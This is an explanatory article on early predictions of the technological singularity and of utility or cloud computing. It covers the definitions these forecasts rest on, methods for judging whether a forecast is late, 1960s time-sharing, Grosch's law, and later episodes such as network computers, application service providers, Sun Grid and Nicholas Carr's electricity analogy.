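# Early predictions of the technological singularity and universal cloud computing, and whether they are running late

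## What was predicted and how to tell whether it is late

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and further change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. Universal cloud computing is a predicted economy in which organisations rent computing over a network, much as they buy electricity, and few own computers. Both ideas took shape around 1960. Enthusiasts have been putting dates on them ever since, and some of those dates have passed. Whether the predictions are running late depends a good deal on what the forecasters meant.

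### Meanings of "singularity"

The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technical progress approaching a "singularity" in human history, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its present use in the 1980s and 1990s. It has since taken on more meanings, and Sandberg (2009) counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Three of them matter most for checking a predicted date.

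An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines that can design better machines improve themselves faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in the 1960s, and the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later described three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is that AI will come before long, AI+ soon after it and AI++ soon after that, unless something such as a war or a deliberate halt prevents it. The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design one better than any they could have designed. Since people designed the first machine,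 it can design one better than itself, and its successor can do the same. A critic can accept that AI and AI+ will come and still doubt that each gain in intelligence leads to another of similar size.

Parts of the loop also run at different speeds. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that improves chip production. Software has the shortest delay, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

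In a second meaning, the singularity is a horizon beyond which people cannot predict what will happen. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) called it "a point where our models must be discarded". Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), explained the reasoning using IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. A person who could predict its moves would have to play chess as well as it did. By the same logic, nobody can predict what a mind smarter than every human would do. In this sense, the singularity arrives when such a mind is created, whether or not it goes on to redesign itself.

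"Singularity" can also mean growth that becomes mathematically infinite in a finite time. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level machines take over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, speed passes every finite level within four years. This is physically impossible, as Chalmers grants, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought literally infinite progress plausible. Such a curve can still give a date by which growth must stop following the old trend.

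Yudkowsky complained that writers mix these ideas together although their strong forms conflict. For example, anyone who describes 2099 by extending today's hardware trends past the arrival of superhuman machines denies the horizon beyond which prediction fails, and assumes that the machines will not speed up the trends. Forecasters have also dated different events. According to Chalmers, the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2005 predicted human-level AI (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do) for 2030, Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Yudkowsky in 1996 predicted the singularity itself for 2021.

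### Meanings of "ubiquitous"

NIST, the US standards agency, says its official definition of cloud computing went through 15 drafts. The final version, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), lists five features. Customers obtain computing without dealing with the supplier's staff, and they reach it over a network from ordinary devices. The supplier pools its machines among many users, capacity grows and shrinks with demand, and the supplier meters each customer's use. The service may be a finished program such as web-based email, tools for running the customer's own programs, or plain processing and storage.

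A public cloud is open to anyone and sits on the supplier's premises. A private cloud serves a single organisation, which may own it and keep it in its own buildings. A company can therefore own every computer it uses and still count as a cloud user.

The official definition of cloud computing uses the word "ubiquitous" to describe access, meaning that customers can reach the service from anywhere. Forecasters usually use it to describe adoption, but they differ widely on how much adoption they mean. On the weakest reading, most firms buy some cloud service, so a company with many servers of its own counts if its staff use rented email. On a stronger reading, most workloads run in the cloud. A workload is a program or set of programs, with its data, that an organisation runs.

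The strongest version of the universal cloud computing prediction is that hardly anyone will own computers. The writer Nicholas Carr predicted something close to this in *The Big Switch* (2008). He expected central suppliers to replace companies' own systems, even at the largest companies, though perhaps over decades. *Cloud Computing and Electricity*, a 2010 article in *Communications of the ACM*, replies among other things that many businesses still generate their own electricity or steam. If so, even electricity would fail a strict test of whether central supply has replaced private supply, more than a century after the first power stations.

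### What makes a forecast late

To judge whether a forecast is late, a reader needs to know what event it predicts, by what date, and how to tell whether the event has happened. Ideally the forecaster also gives a probability. Old forecasts seldom include all of this. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, studied the record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he could learn little from it.

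One of his examples, a 1964 forecast relevant to cloud computing, was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made that true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even when a predicted event is clear, there may be no usable measure of it. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers tried to check it, but the sources they found had no figures for exactly that year.

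Vinge's paper gives two deadlines. The abstract says "within thirty years", which means 2023. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years, so to avoid what he called "relative-time ambiguity" he also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, only the 2023 deadline has passed.

A prediction is also hard to judge if it states its confidence vaguely. In the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe how American intelligence analysts warned in 1951 of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would invade Yugoslavia. When one of them asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, the answers ran from 20% to 80%. Even when a forecast gives a probability, one outcome is not enough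 to judge it. An online prediction market gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Barack Obama's health-care law. The court upheld it, but events given a 75% chance should fail to happen one time in four.

Forecasting researchers deal with this by averaging over many forecasts. A common measure, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 75% forecast above scores 0.56, which is poor. But a forecaster who always says 75% and is right three times in four averages 0.19, which beats the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Singularity forecasters have mostly given one or two dates each, often without a probability, so they can rarely be scored this way. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* points out that when a forecaster gives a date at 50% confidence, the event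 should come after it about half the time, so a single miss is weak evidence of bad judgment.

The definition alone can determine whether a prediction counts as late, as an invented example shows. Suppose an economy has 100 firms that run ten workloads each, and a consultant predicted in 2010 that cloud computing would be ubiquitous by the end of 2025. At that date, 92 firms rent at least one cloud service, and four own no servers. Of the 1,000 workloads, 450 run in a public cloud, and that number rises by 20 a year.

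| What "ubiquitous" means | The count at the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most firms buy some cloud service | 92 of 100 firms | On time |
| Most workloads run in a public cloud | 450 of 1,000 workloads | Late, and due in 2028 at the present pace |
| Most workloads run in any cloud, including 100 in private clouds | 550 of 1,000 workloads | On time |
| Hardly anyone owns computers | 4 of 100 firms own no servers | Very late |

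Whether real forecasts about machine intelligence were late also depends on how they are read. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. If playing chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, but 2000 was much too early if the machines must also do the other things clever people do.

### Closed and open forecasts

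A closed forecast is one whose date has passed, so anyone can score it if its terms are clear enough. Good's expectation of an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000 is closed, and so is Yudkowsky's forecast of 2021, which he had disowned years before the date arrived. The date of an open forecast is still ahead, and observers can judge only its progress. Vinge (2010) recalls in *The Technological Singularity* that his friends wanted a progress report ("are we on schedule?"), and he answered by keeping his original window.

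Answering that question requires some idea of what the world should look like halfway. This is fairly easy for the cloud, because the share of workloads can be tracked from year to year. Machine intelligence has no agreed scale, and progress may be deceptive. Sandberg describes a simple model, taken from Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low start. People notice little for decades, because they are bad at distinguishing levels of intelligence below the human one, and then the machine crosses the narrow human range in what looks like a sudden leap. If this is right, slow visible progress is weak evidence that an open forecast is late, and the forecast is hard to criticise before its date.

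Judging by closed forecasts alone introduces a different distortion. AI Impacts illustrates it in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* with a made-up history in which people always divide their guesses evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. If they guess in 1980, 1990 and 2000, and no human-level machine has appeared by the end of 2010, six of the nine guesses have failed: three that looked ten years ahead, two that looked twenty and one that looked thirty. A reader who studied only these failures would wrongly conclude that forecasters favour short dates, because the three guesses still open all looked twenty or thirty years ahead.

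### Which forecasts people remember

Bold forecasts are also remembered better than cautious ones. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of the best-known early promises about AI and found them less solid than their fame suggests. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and the article has other serious errors. His colleague John McCarthy's guess of "five to 500 years" is repeated less often.

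Surveys give a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought, because people who expect nothing dramatic will answer a questionnaire but rarely write an article about it. In a 1972 survey of computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected adult-level machines within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The median answer was 50 years. The six public statements from before 1980 in a collection that AI Impacts examined all gave less than 30 years. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only six statements and the survey seems to have offered no choices between 20 and 50 years.

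The way people collect forecasts can add to the bias. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. One data set included Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's equally public prediction that none would. AI Impacts, in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, estimates the combined effect of such habits at less than a decade. The choice of career may have a larger effect, because people who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts found that researchers who aim at general intelligence gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. Some of that gap could come from knowledge rather than bias, and the data cannot separate the two.

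People remember lucky predictions as well as spectacular misses. Someone who forecasts upheaval every year will predict the rare upheaval that a more careful colleague misses. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* shows with a formal model that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, and supports this result with two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts. Being right about one date for cloud computing or thinking machines is therefore weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than it seems.

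### Why the two predictions belong together

Both predictions drew on the falling cost of computing. *Cloud Computing and Electricity* estimates that the basic computing power of a $200 iPod would have cost a billion dollars in 1976. Vinge based his window for the singularity largely on steady hardware progress. Chalmers thought this was a poor guide because, in his view, the history of AI showed that software was the bigger obstacle. Cheaper hardware lets a central cloud supplier charge less, but it also makes it more affordable for people to own their own computers.

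Some of the same people were behind both ideas. McCarthy's web page *Of Historical Interest* lists both his 1955 proposal for a summer project on artificial intelligence and a 1959 memo on time-sharing, which lets many users at terminals share one large computer at the same time. In 1961 he suggested that a utility might one day sell computing to the public. In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing*, McCarthy (1983) explains that AI was his main interest, and that he was working as an AI consultant around 1960 when he described time-sharing to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He writes that his chief technical mistake in 1959 was underestimating how much computing capacity time-sharing would need.

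The two futures now depend on each other. Companies train and run most large AI models in data centres, many of which belong to the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centres worldwide and rent out much of the capacity. A shortage of data centres can therefore hold AI back. Demand for AI also increases cloud companies' sales, so cloud spending can rise steeply even in a year when no firm gives up any of its own computers.

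## The computer utility of the 1960s

Around 1960, most computer users handed a deck of punched cards to an operator, who ran the jobs in batches, and came back later for the printed results. A typing mistake could waste a day. Time-sharing let users type at a terminal and get an answer within seconds. It also persuaded a number of engineers and executives that central suppliers would soon sell computing to everyone, and some of them predicted when this would happen.

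### How time-sharing worked

McCarthy used "time-sharing" to mean an operating system (the program that manages a computer) that lets each user behave as though he alone controlled the machine. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated an early version in November 1961 on an IBM mainframe. Two years later Project MAC, a military-funded research programme at MIT, began running an improved version for users across the campus. Its director explained the mechanism in a progress report, *The MAC System* (Fano, 1964).

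Users typed on teletypewriters connected to the computer by telephone lines. A small communications computer collected their keystrokes. Half of the main computer's memory permanently held a program called the supervisor, and the other half was for users' programs. The supervisor gave one user's program a short turn on the processor. When a clock interrupted the program, the supervisor could copy it and its half-finished work onto a magnetic drum, then load and start another user's program. Filling or emptying half the memory took about a second. On the first user's next turn, the program resumed where it had stopped.

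Time-sharing works because people are much slower than computers. Fano's demonstration session in June 1964 lasted 63 minutes and used 1.3 minutes of computer time, or about 2%. If everyone used the machine that lightly, 30 simultaneous users would keep it busy about 60% of the time. By 1967 each of MIT's two machines could serve up to 30 people at once and usually answered short requests within a few seconds. But swapping programs in and out of memory wasted time. While Fano typed in one short program, the computer spent 0.8 seconds on his work and 3.6 seconds on swapping. The special equipment also made the installation about 50% more expensive than an ordinary one.

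Because the users were scattered, the system also had to do clerical work. It checked passwords, recorded how much computer time and storage each person used, and printed account statements on request. It could therefore serve distant customers over telephone lines and charge them by use, as a power company does.

### Proposals for a public utility

The comparison with power companies is slightly older than working time-sharing systems. *As a Utility* (Lindh, 2016) traces it to the computer executive Walter Bauer, who proposed in 1958 that each large city should have one or more "super computers". Organisations would buy time on them much as households buy power and water. In a 1961 lecture at MIT, McCarthy used the telephone system as his model. Subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used but would have all the programming languages of a very large system, and some might sell their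 own services to other subscribers. McCarthy gave no date and made the prediction conditional on the spread of the kind of computer he was advocating.

In March 1965 the telegraph company Western Union proposed to become a nationwide "information utility" that would store, process and distribute information for businesses, hospitals, government and the general public. *Cloud computing, circa 1965*, a post on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, includes long extracts from the business plan. The company already saw no substantial technical obstacle. It argued that larger computers, like larger turbines, produced each unit of output more cheaply, within limits, so a utility could serve customers for less than they would spend on serving themselves.

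*The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964), published in *The Atlantic* the year before, made the argument more carefully. It listed three ways in which computing differs from electricity. Anyone can push a plug into a socket, but computers seemed forbidding and were far from most potential users. Electrical appliances have their functions built in, while a general-purpose computer does nearly all the work and needs little from the terminal. Electricity is a uniform product that flows one way, while a person at a terminal steers the computation as it runs. Greenberger, who taught management at MIT, thought these differences made the form of the new industry uncertain but did not "kill the dream". He could not tell whether it would be a regulated monopoly, but if it was private, he expected one or two giant firms to dominate it. He also asked whether some large companies would run their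 own information utilities, as some ran their own power plants.

The Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill published the book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* in 1966. *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing*, an entry on the website History of Information, credits him with several ideas that became standard half a century later, including supply that expands with demand and seems infinite to the customer. According to Lindh, Parkhill expected computer utilities to be more numerous and more complex than traditional utilities. He foresaw computerised shopping and electronic libraries, as well as surveillance, censorship and unemployment.

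These writers attached dates to claims of different strength. Fano (1967), in *The Computer Utility and the Community*, wrote that it was "technically possible" to develop, over the next decade, networks of powerful computers that would serve the public at large. This engineering claim could be true even if nobody built such a network. Manley Irwin, an economist at the US communications regulator, went further in 1966, writing that data centres were expected to sell computing power to the general public within ten years, somewhat as utilities sold electricity. History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* quotes the belief of General Electric's managers, in about 1969, that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own generating plant. This is the strongest form of the universal cloud prediction, and its deadline was about 1989.

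### Grosch's law

Western Union's turbine argument could also be expressed mathematically. In the early 1950s the computer scientist Herbert Grosch proposed that a computer's power rises as the square of its price, or P = kC², where P is the power, C is the price and k is a constant for the technology of the day. The cost of one unit of computing is then C/P = 1/(kC), which falls as the machine gets bigger.

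Suppose a $250,000 computer does one unit of work, and a computer that costs four times as much, $1 million, does sixteen. Each unit costs $62,500 on the large computer, a quarter of what it costs on the small one. Sixteen firms that share the large computer instead of each buying a small one save $187,500 each, before the cost of sharing it.

Greenberger warned that the overhead of sharing a computer, which included supervising users' programs and moving them around memory, could push the real cost to several times what a simple calculation implied. In the example above, quadrupling the cost would wipe out the whole saving. Greenberger expected new machines designed for time-sharing to remove most of this overhead. The expense of terminals and telephone lines was harder to solve. They made up about 20% of the cost of running MIT's system, and Fano expected that in most cases they would eventually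 cost more than the computing.

This forecast by Fano explains much of what happened next. Between 1965 and 1975, integrated circuits cut the cost of computing power about a hundredfold. If every price in the example falls by that much, the small computer costs $2,500 and a share of the large one costs $625. Grosch's law still holds, and a share still costs a quarter as much as the small computer, but the firm saves only $1,875, and a terminal and a telephone line can easily cost more than that.

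The law then failed. Minicomputers, which were small and cheap enough for a single department or laboratory, had become a major part of the industry by 1969, and 91 new companies brought them to market between 1968 and 1972. In the 1970s manufacturers began to put a whole processor on one chip. Makers of large computers sold few copies of each model, but a factory could make these microprocessors in enormous numbers and spread the design cost over all of them, so the smallest machines now had the lowest cost per unit of computing.

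### The rise and fall of time-sharing companies

For some years the computer utility looked like a sound business. About 150 companies formed between 1964 and 1969 to sell time-sharing, according to the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing as a Business*. Some customers followed the utility's promoters' advice. In 1971 Harvard's computing centre, which had lost $1.6 million in seven years, returned its two rented mainframes, cut its staff by 40% and bought its computing from outside suppliers.

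The industry grew quickly but fell well short of the forecasts. By late 1966 *Business Week* was predicting a $2.5 billion time-sharing market within five years. Datapro, a publisher of guides for computer buyers, estimated the actual 1971 figure at about $400 million, even including remote batch work (jobs sent over a line for processing without a live dialogue). Datapro's own forecasts for 1975 also fell, from around $2 billion in *All About Computer Time-Sharing Services* (1970) to $1.4 billion in its 1972 edition.

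The first crisis came in 1970. *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service* (2009), a column by the historian Martin Campbell-Kelly in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how customers in a recession cut spending on rented computing as readily as on business travel. Shares in University Computing, which had computer centres in 30 American states and a dozen countries, fell from $186 to $17. *History of Computer Communications* puts more weight on telephone charges, which it says made time-sharing unprofitable once terminals were more than a hundred miles from the computer. That can't have been true for every company, because the industry recovered and its leaders went on to serve thousands of customers over long distances. One of them, Tymshare, built its own data network and had almost 3,000 employees by 1978.

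*Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965–1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008), the fullest economic history of the business, concludes that time-sharing was a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolescent. According to Campbell-Kelly's column, time-sharing cost $10 to $20 an hour, and a regular user might pay $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. A personal computer paid for itself in well under a year, responded instantly and needed no telephone line. Campbell-Kelly dates the collapse of time-sharing to 1983 and 1984.

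Other accounts give more causes. The Computer History Museum attributes Tymshare's decline to minicomputers and the recession of the early 1980s. Software Memories' *Software delivery and pricing* adds cheaper mainframes and an accounting motive. A software company that sold a program outright could report the revenue at once and look more profitable than one that rented it out. All of these except the recession made it easier or more attractive for customers to own what they had been renting.

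In an appendix to their article, Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz tested whether time-sharing reduced the number of computers that organisations bought, using figures for American computer shipments from 1958 to 1978. They allowed the growth trend to change in 1965, when commercial time-sharing began, and controlled for the price of computers and the size of the economy. Growth fell from about 20% a year to about 11%. They say this is consistent with renting having replaced buying but does not prove it. The test would also pick up anything else that changed at about the same time, such as the arrival of IBM's very successful System/360 mainframes, which the company began delivering in 1965.

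Whatever the effect was, it did not last. By 1989 companies owned far more computers than they had in 1969, so General Electric's forecast failed completely. Irwin's had failed by 1976, when the customers were still mainly businesses and institutions. Renting survived where the supplier sold a finished service instead of raw computing. Automatic Data Processing, which began preparing other firms' payrolls in 1949, still produced the pay cheques of one in six American workers when Campbell-Kelly wrote in 2009.

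### Computing in the home

McCarthy applied the utility idea to the home in a paper for a 1970 conference in Bordeaux, and in 2000 he added footnotes assessing his predictions. In McCarthy (1972), each home has a keyboard and a screen connected by telephone to a time-shared computer. The computer's files hold every book, magazine and newspaper, along with airline schedules and the family's own documents. People can read, shop, book flights and look up what other customers thought of a product, and a high-school student who writes well enough can compete with *The New Yorker*.

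McCarthy claimed "quite a few prophet points" for this, and he deserved them. He noted in his footnotes that online reservations, personalised reading lists and courses taken at home had all arrived by 2000. He was wrong to expect that readers would simply screen out advertising, and he was too optimistic about prices. A good display terminal at the end of a telephone line cost about $10,000 in 1970, and he expected one for $500 to $1,000 by 1975. "It didn't happen that soon," he wrote, because the terminals were too elaborate.

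McCarthy's largest error was about who would own the equipment. He had not anticipated the personal computer, and he had underestimated how many computers the world would need. The mistake was reasonable given the price of storage. In 1970, keeping a private copy of a book on a magnetic disk would have cost $5 to $10 a month, so a shared central library looked like the only affordable arrangement. McCarthy hoped a new laser device would lower the cost to about $4 a book. But engineers kept improving magnetic disks, and by 2000 it was much cheaper to keep a book on one's own disk than on a shelf.

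At the end of his article, Greenberger wrote that by 2000, if nothing unexpected got in the way, online computer service from an information utility might be "as commonplace" as the telephone was in 1964. Census figures show that about 78% of American households had a telephone in 1960 and 87% in 1970, so the share in 1964 was a little over 80%. In August 2000 the Census Bureau found internet access in 41.5% of households. By that measure, online service was about half as common as Greenberger had suggested. Home internet access did not pass 80% until the middle of the 2010s, which makes the forecast roughly fifteen years late.

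Household access may be too strict a test, because many people without a connection at home went online at work, at school or in a library. About half of American adults used the internet in 2000. The test is also too generous in one respect, because Greenberger predicted that a utility would supply the computing, and in 2000 a family that wanted to go online normally bought a computer first. Internet providers mostly sold the connection. Email, search and shopping sites ran on distant machines, but word processors, games and family records were usually on the computer at home. The 41.5% figure measures how far online services had spread, but it is weak evidence of whether people had stopped owning computers. In 2000, 51% of households owned one, more than had internet access.

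### Large machines and cheap ones

Some critics deny that the writers of the 1960s predicted the cloud. The security researcher Robert Graham argued this just after McCarthy's death, in Errata Security's *Cloud Computing is a Commodity, not a Utility* (2011). McCarthy imagined one big mainframe with many users, whereas Amazon's service, the model for the modern cloud, is a network of thousands of machines. The industry reached that design through the personal computer, which had broken up the old centralised system. Graham also argued that a "public utility" means a regulated monopoly, but cloud computing is a commodity like oil or copper, which customers can buy from any seller.

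The point about monopoly is weak. Greenberger left the question of regulation open, and Fano suggested that competing companies could link their systems so that customers would see a single network, much as banks clear one another's cheques. McCarthy himself argued in 1970 that time-sharing was not a natural monopoly and wanted laws to protect competition.

Graham is more convincing about hardware. Bauer wanted a few supercomputers in each city, and Western Union's argument depended on large machines being cheaper per unit, which stopped being true. Even so, Western Union planned "linked systems of computers", and SIGCIS's *Frictions in the Cloud* notes that the designers of early computer networks hoped to draw power from whichever machine had some to spare. They lacked a good way to make thousands of machines interchangeable. In MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011), the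 computer scientist Simson Garfinkel says the big change since McCarthy's lecture is virtualization, software that creates just the computing resources a customer needs and returns them to a common pool afterwards.

One of Graham's readers, Sam Johnston, replied that "utility" describes how customers receive computing, whatever equipment the supplier uses. That seems the right way to judge the forecasts, since a household doesn't care whether its electricity comes from one large turbine or a thousand small ones. McCarthy and Parkhill were mainly describing a service that people would use over a wire and pay for according to how much they used. They were right about that, although the economic argument that others based on large machines was wrong.

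It also makes the timing harder to judge. A reader of Carr's blog objected that Western Union had described exactly what the big time-sharing companies were delivering in the 1970s. If so, the computer utility reached business customers roughly on schedule, but most of them later left it. Mirowski (2017), in *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again*, questions whether a true computer utility has existed in either period, since nobody has settled what the term means.

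Campbell-Kelly argues that rented computing returned because the costs that had ended time-sharing reversed. By the 2000s communication was almost free, while security problems and constant software upgrades had made it expensive for companies to look after their own machines.

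## Cloud computing as the new electricity grid, 1995 to 2010

In the mid-1990s, the cost of maintaining personal computers revived the idea of computing over a network, and within ten years its promoters were again comparing themselves to power companies.

### Network computers

In September 1995 Larry Ellison, chief executive of the database company Oracle, told a conference in Paris that PC hardware and support could cost $5,000 a year per desk. He proposed a $400 to $500 terminal that would keep its software and files on the network. According to a report of the speech in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, he thought people wanted to plug into the wall for power and "plug in to get data".

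Oracle called this device a network computer. Unlike the terminals of the 1960s, it had its own processor and memory, so it could download programs from a server and run them itself. Technicians could update a program on the server instead of on each desktop machine. Ellison claimed that this cut management costs by about 40%.

In March 1997, Ellison said network computers would outsell PCs nine to one by 2000, according to CMP Media's *Oracle CEO Ellison* (1997). A month later, he expected them to be only a majority of machines sold in 2000, at about 100 million units, as The Japan Times' *Oracle head sees future in networks* (1997) reported. Both forecasts failed. Tech Monitor recalled that people in the industry already considered network computers a disappointment in 1998. Oracle's offshoot Network Computer Inc. renamed itself Liberate Technologies when it prepared to sell shares.

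Falling computer prices contributed to the network computer's failure, as they had to the decline of time-sharing. IT World Canada's *Can Ellison win once again?* points out that PCs soon cost less than $1,000. At that price, a buyer saved at most about $500 by choosing the less capable network computer. *Failing to disrupt* (Ford and Garnsey, 2007) puts more weight on the lack of complementary products and markets. The PC already had a mature supply of these, and the network computer never gained enough of them to look like a safe choice. Almost 200 million PCs were sold in 2005.

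TechRadar's *It's cheaper for you and more profitable for us* (2026) credits Ellison with foreseeing that programs would move to servers and be sold by subscription. That is fair, but the forecast he put a date on was about devices. People kept their PCs and added smartphones and tablets.

### Application service providers

In the late 1990s hundreds of firms calling themselves application service providers, or ASPs, began using existing kinds of computer to rent out other companies' software. They ran the programs in their own data centres and charged customers a monthly fee. Often the program ran entirely on the ASP's server, which sent pictures of the screen to the customer's PC. This let customers use demanding software even on an old PC, but every mouse movement had to travel to the data centre and back, so the image could lag behind the user's hand.

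*Analyzing the Application Asp Concept*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, noted that a 1967 definition of time-sharing still fitted application service providers (ASPs) well. But customers in the 1960s shared a computer because processors were expensive, while ASPs mainly saved money on support. One team of specialists could look after the same program for many small firms that could not each afford a specialist.

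In August 2000 the research firm Gartner forecast that the market for application service providers (ASPs) would grow from $1 billion in 1999 to more than $25.3 billion in 2004. It also expected 60% of the roughly 480 existing ASPs to fail by the end of 2001 and the name to fall out of use, according to Internet News' *Research Firm Bullish on ASP Market*. The shake-out happened and the name disappeared, but spending in 2004 was about $4.2 billion, a sixth of the forecast. Cooney recalls another forecast from the height of the boom, of $22 billion by 2003.

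The dot-com crash cut off the ASPs' funding, but their product also had a problem. Datamation's *Faulty assumptions give way to ASP reality* reports that ASPs had expected customers to accept standard software, while most needed to alter at least 10% of it to suit their procedures and older systems. An ASP that customizes its software for every client has to employ consultants for each one, and loses much of what it saves by sharing. Salesforce, founded in 1999, avoided the problem by writing a single sales-management program for the web that all its customers shared.

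### Sun Grid and Amazon's first services

Sun Microsystems, a maker of large computers, tried selling processing power itself. Its announcement, *Industry's First Pay-for-Use Computing Grid* (2004), offered processors at $1 an hour and compared the service with telephones, power and water. In *Sun Powers Up the Sun Grid* (2005), the company added storage at $1 per gigabyte per month. Its chief executive, Scott McNealy, expected customers to move from custom-built data centres to standardised ones and eventually to a utility.

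At Sun's price, a processor running all year would cost $8,760, so the service made little sense for steady work. It suited a customer who needed 1,000 processors for ten hours and could rent them for $10,000 instead of buying them. Sun aimed first at simulations and computer graphics, which are easy to split among many processors.

Sun's grid attracted few customers at first. When a news report alleged that it had none, Sun replied that the grid was in commercial use and that thousands were waiting for the public launch, according to Datamation's *Sun ready to light public grid*. The service opened to the American public in March 2006, with payment through PayPal. *Grid Computing For Sale, PayPal Accepted* (Boulton, 2006) reported that customers might wait up to 24 hours for their processors. By 2007, after what Artima calls a slow start, Sun had renamed the service and was trying to attract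 software companies that could sell their own programs on it.

Amazon also introduced its first three cloud services in 2006. They passed messages between programs, stored data and rented out virtual computers, which are software imitations of a separate machine. Customers could install their own programs on a virtual computer and leave them running, so the service suited websites that had to respond to visitors all day as well as occasional large calculations.

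### A world with five computers

While Sun was trying to sell processor-hours, its chief technology officer, Greg Papadopoulos, wrote that the world needed only five computers. He was playing on a remark that people attribute, probably wrongly, to the IBM president Thomas Watson in the 1940s. He used "computer" to mean all the machines that one organisation controlled, wherever they were. Dempsey's *Only five computers network level computing* quotes Papadopoulos's forecast of "more or less, five hyperscale, pan-global" service companies, alongside a few dozen national or regional suppliers and some specialists. He compared this with the energy business and thought the largest of the five might be Chinese. Sun hoped to sell equipment to all of them.

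Others took up the phrase. China Daily (2008) quotes Yahoo's head of research as saying that in a sense there were already only five computers on Earth. It also quotes IBM researchers as suggesting that a single shared computer might run the entire internet. Microsoft's *Trust me, the world needs more than 5 computers* also predicted that a few utility companies would emerge, but that computing power would stay on the desktop as well. Papadopoulos gave no date, so nobody can call his forecast late. He was largely right about the big suppliers, though they emerged without everyone else giving up their own computers.

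In January 2008 Brian Cinque, a data-centre architect at Sun, wrote that the company would close all its internal data centres by 2015. The Register's *Sun will have data centers after all* (2008) reported a month later that Sun's chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz, had withdrawn the plan and said Cinque was only "envisioning a world with no data centers". Oracle bought Sun in 2010, so the prediction could not be checked against an independent Sun in 2015.

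### Carr's argument

Nicholas Carr developed the comparison with electricity most fully. He set it out in a 2005 article, "The End of Corporate Computing", which he later reprinted on his blog, Rough Type (2015), and expanded it in his 2008 book, *The Big Switch*.

The argument starts from general-purpose technologies, which all kinds of companies use for all kinds of work. When such a technology is new, there are few standards and no network to distribute it, so each company has to build its own supply. American companies had built 50,000 private generating plants by 1902, while utilities ran only 3,600 central stations. Computing had developed in the same way, with tens of thousands of corporate data centres running much the same equipment and software.

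Carr then argued that all this duplication was wasteful. He cited a study of six corporate data centres in which most of the 1,000 servers used only 10% to 35% of their processing power. IBM put the figure for desktop computers at 5%. Staff were duplicated too, and about 60% of the average company's computing staff budget went on routine support and maintenance. Slee (2008), in *The Big Switch*, a review of the book, explains that so many servers were idle because many programs had a server to themselves, and it had to be big enough for the program's busiest hour.

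Once a network can carry the product, a central supplier can avoid much of this waste because it serves customers who are busy at different times and spreads its buildings and specialists over more machines. One Gartner analyst estimated that Google could do a computing job for a tenth of a typical company's cost. Carr concluded that competition would eventually force even the largest firms to give up their own computing plants, as it had with electricity. Utilities produced 40% of American electricity in 1907, 70% in 1920 and 80% in 1930.

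Carr thought computing was even better suited to central supply than electricity. A factory that buys power still needs its own motors and lamps, but a computing supplier can run both a customer's programs and the machines they run on. He expected managers' attitudes to be a bigger obstacle than technology. He also held that true utility computing would arrive only when an outside supplier took responsibility for all of a company's computing.

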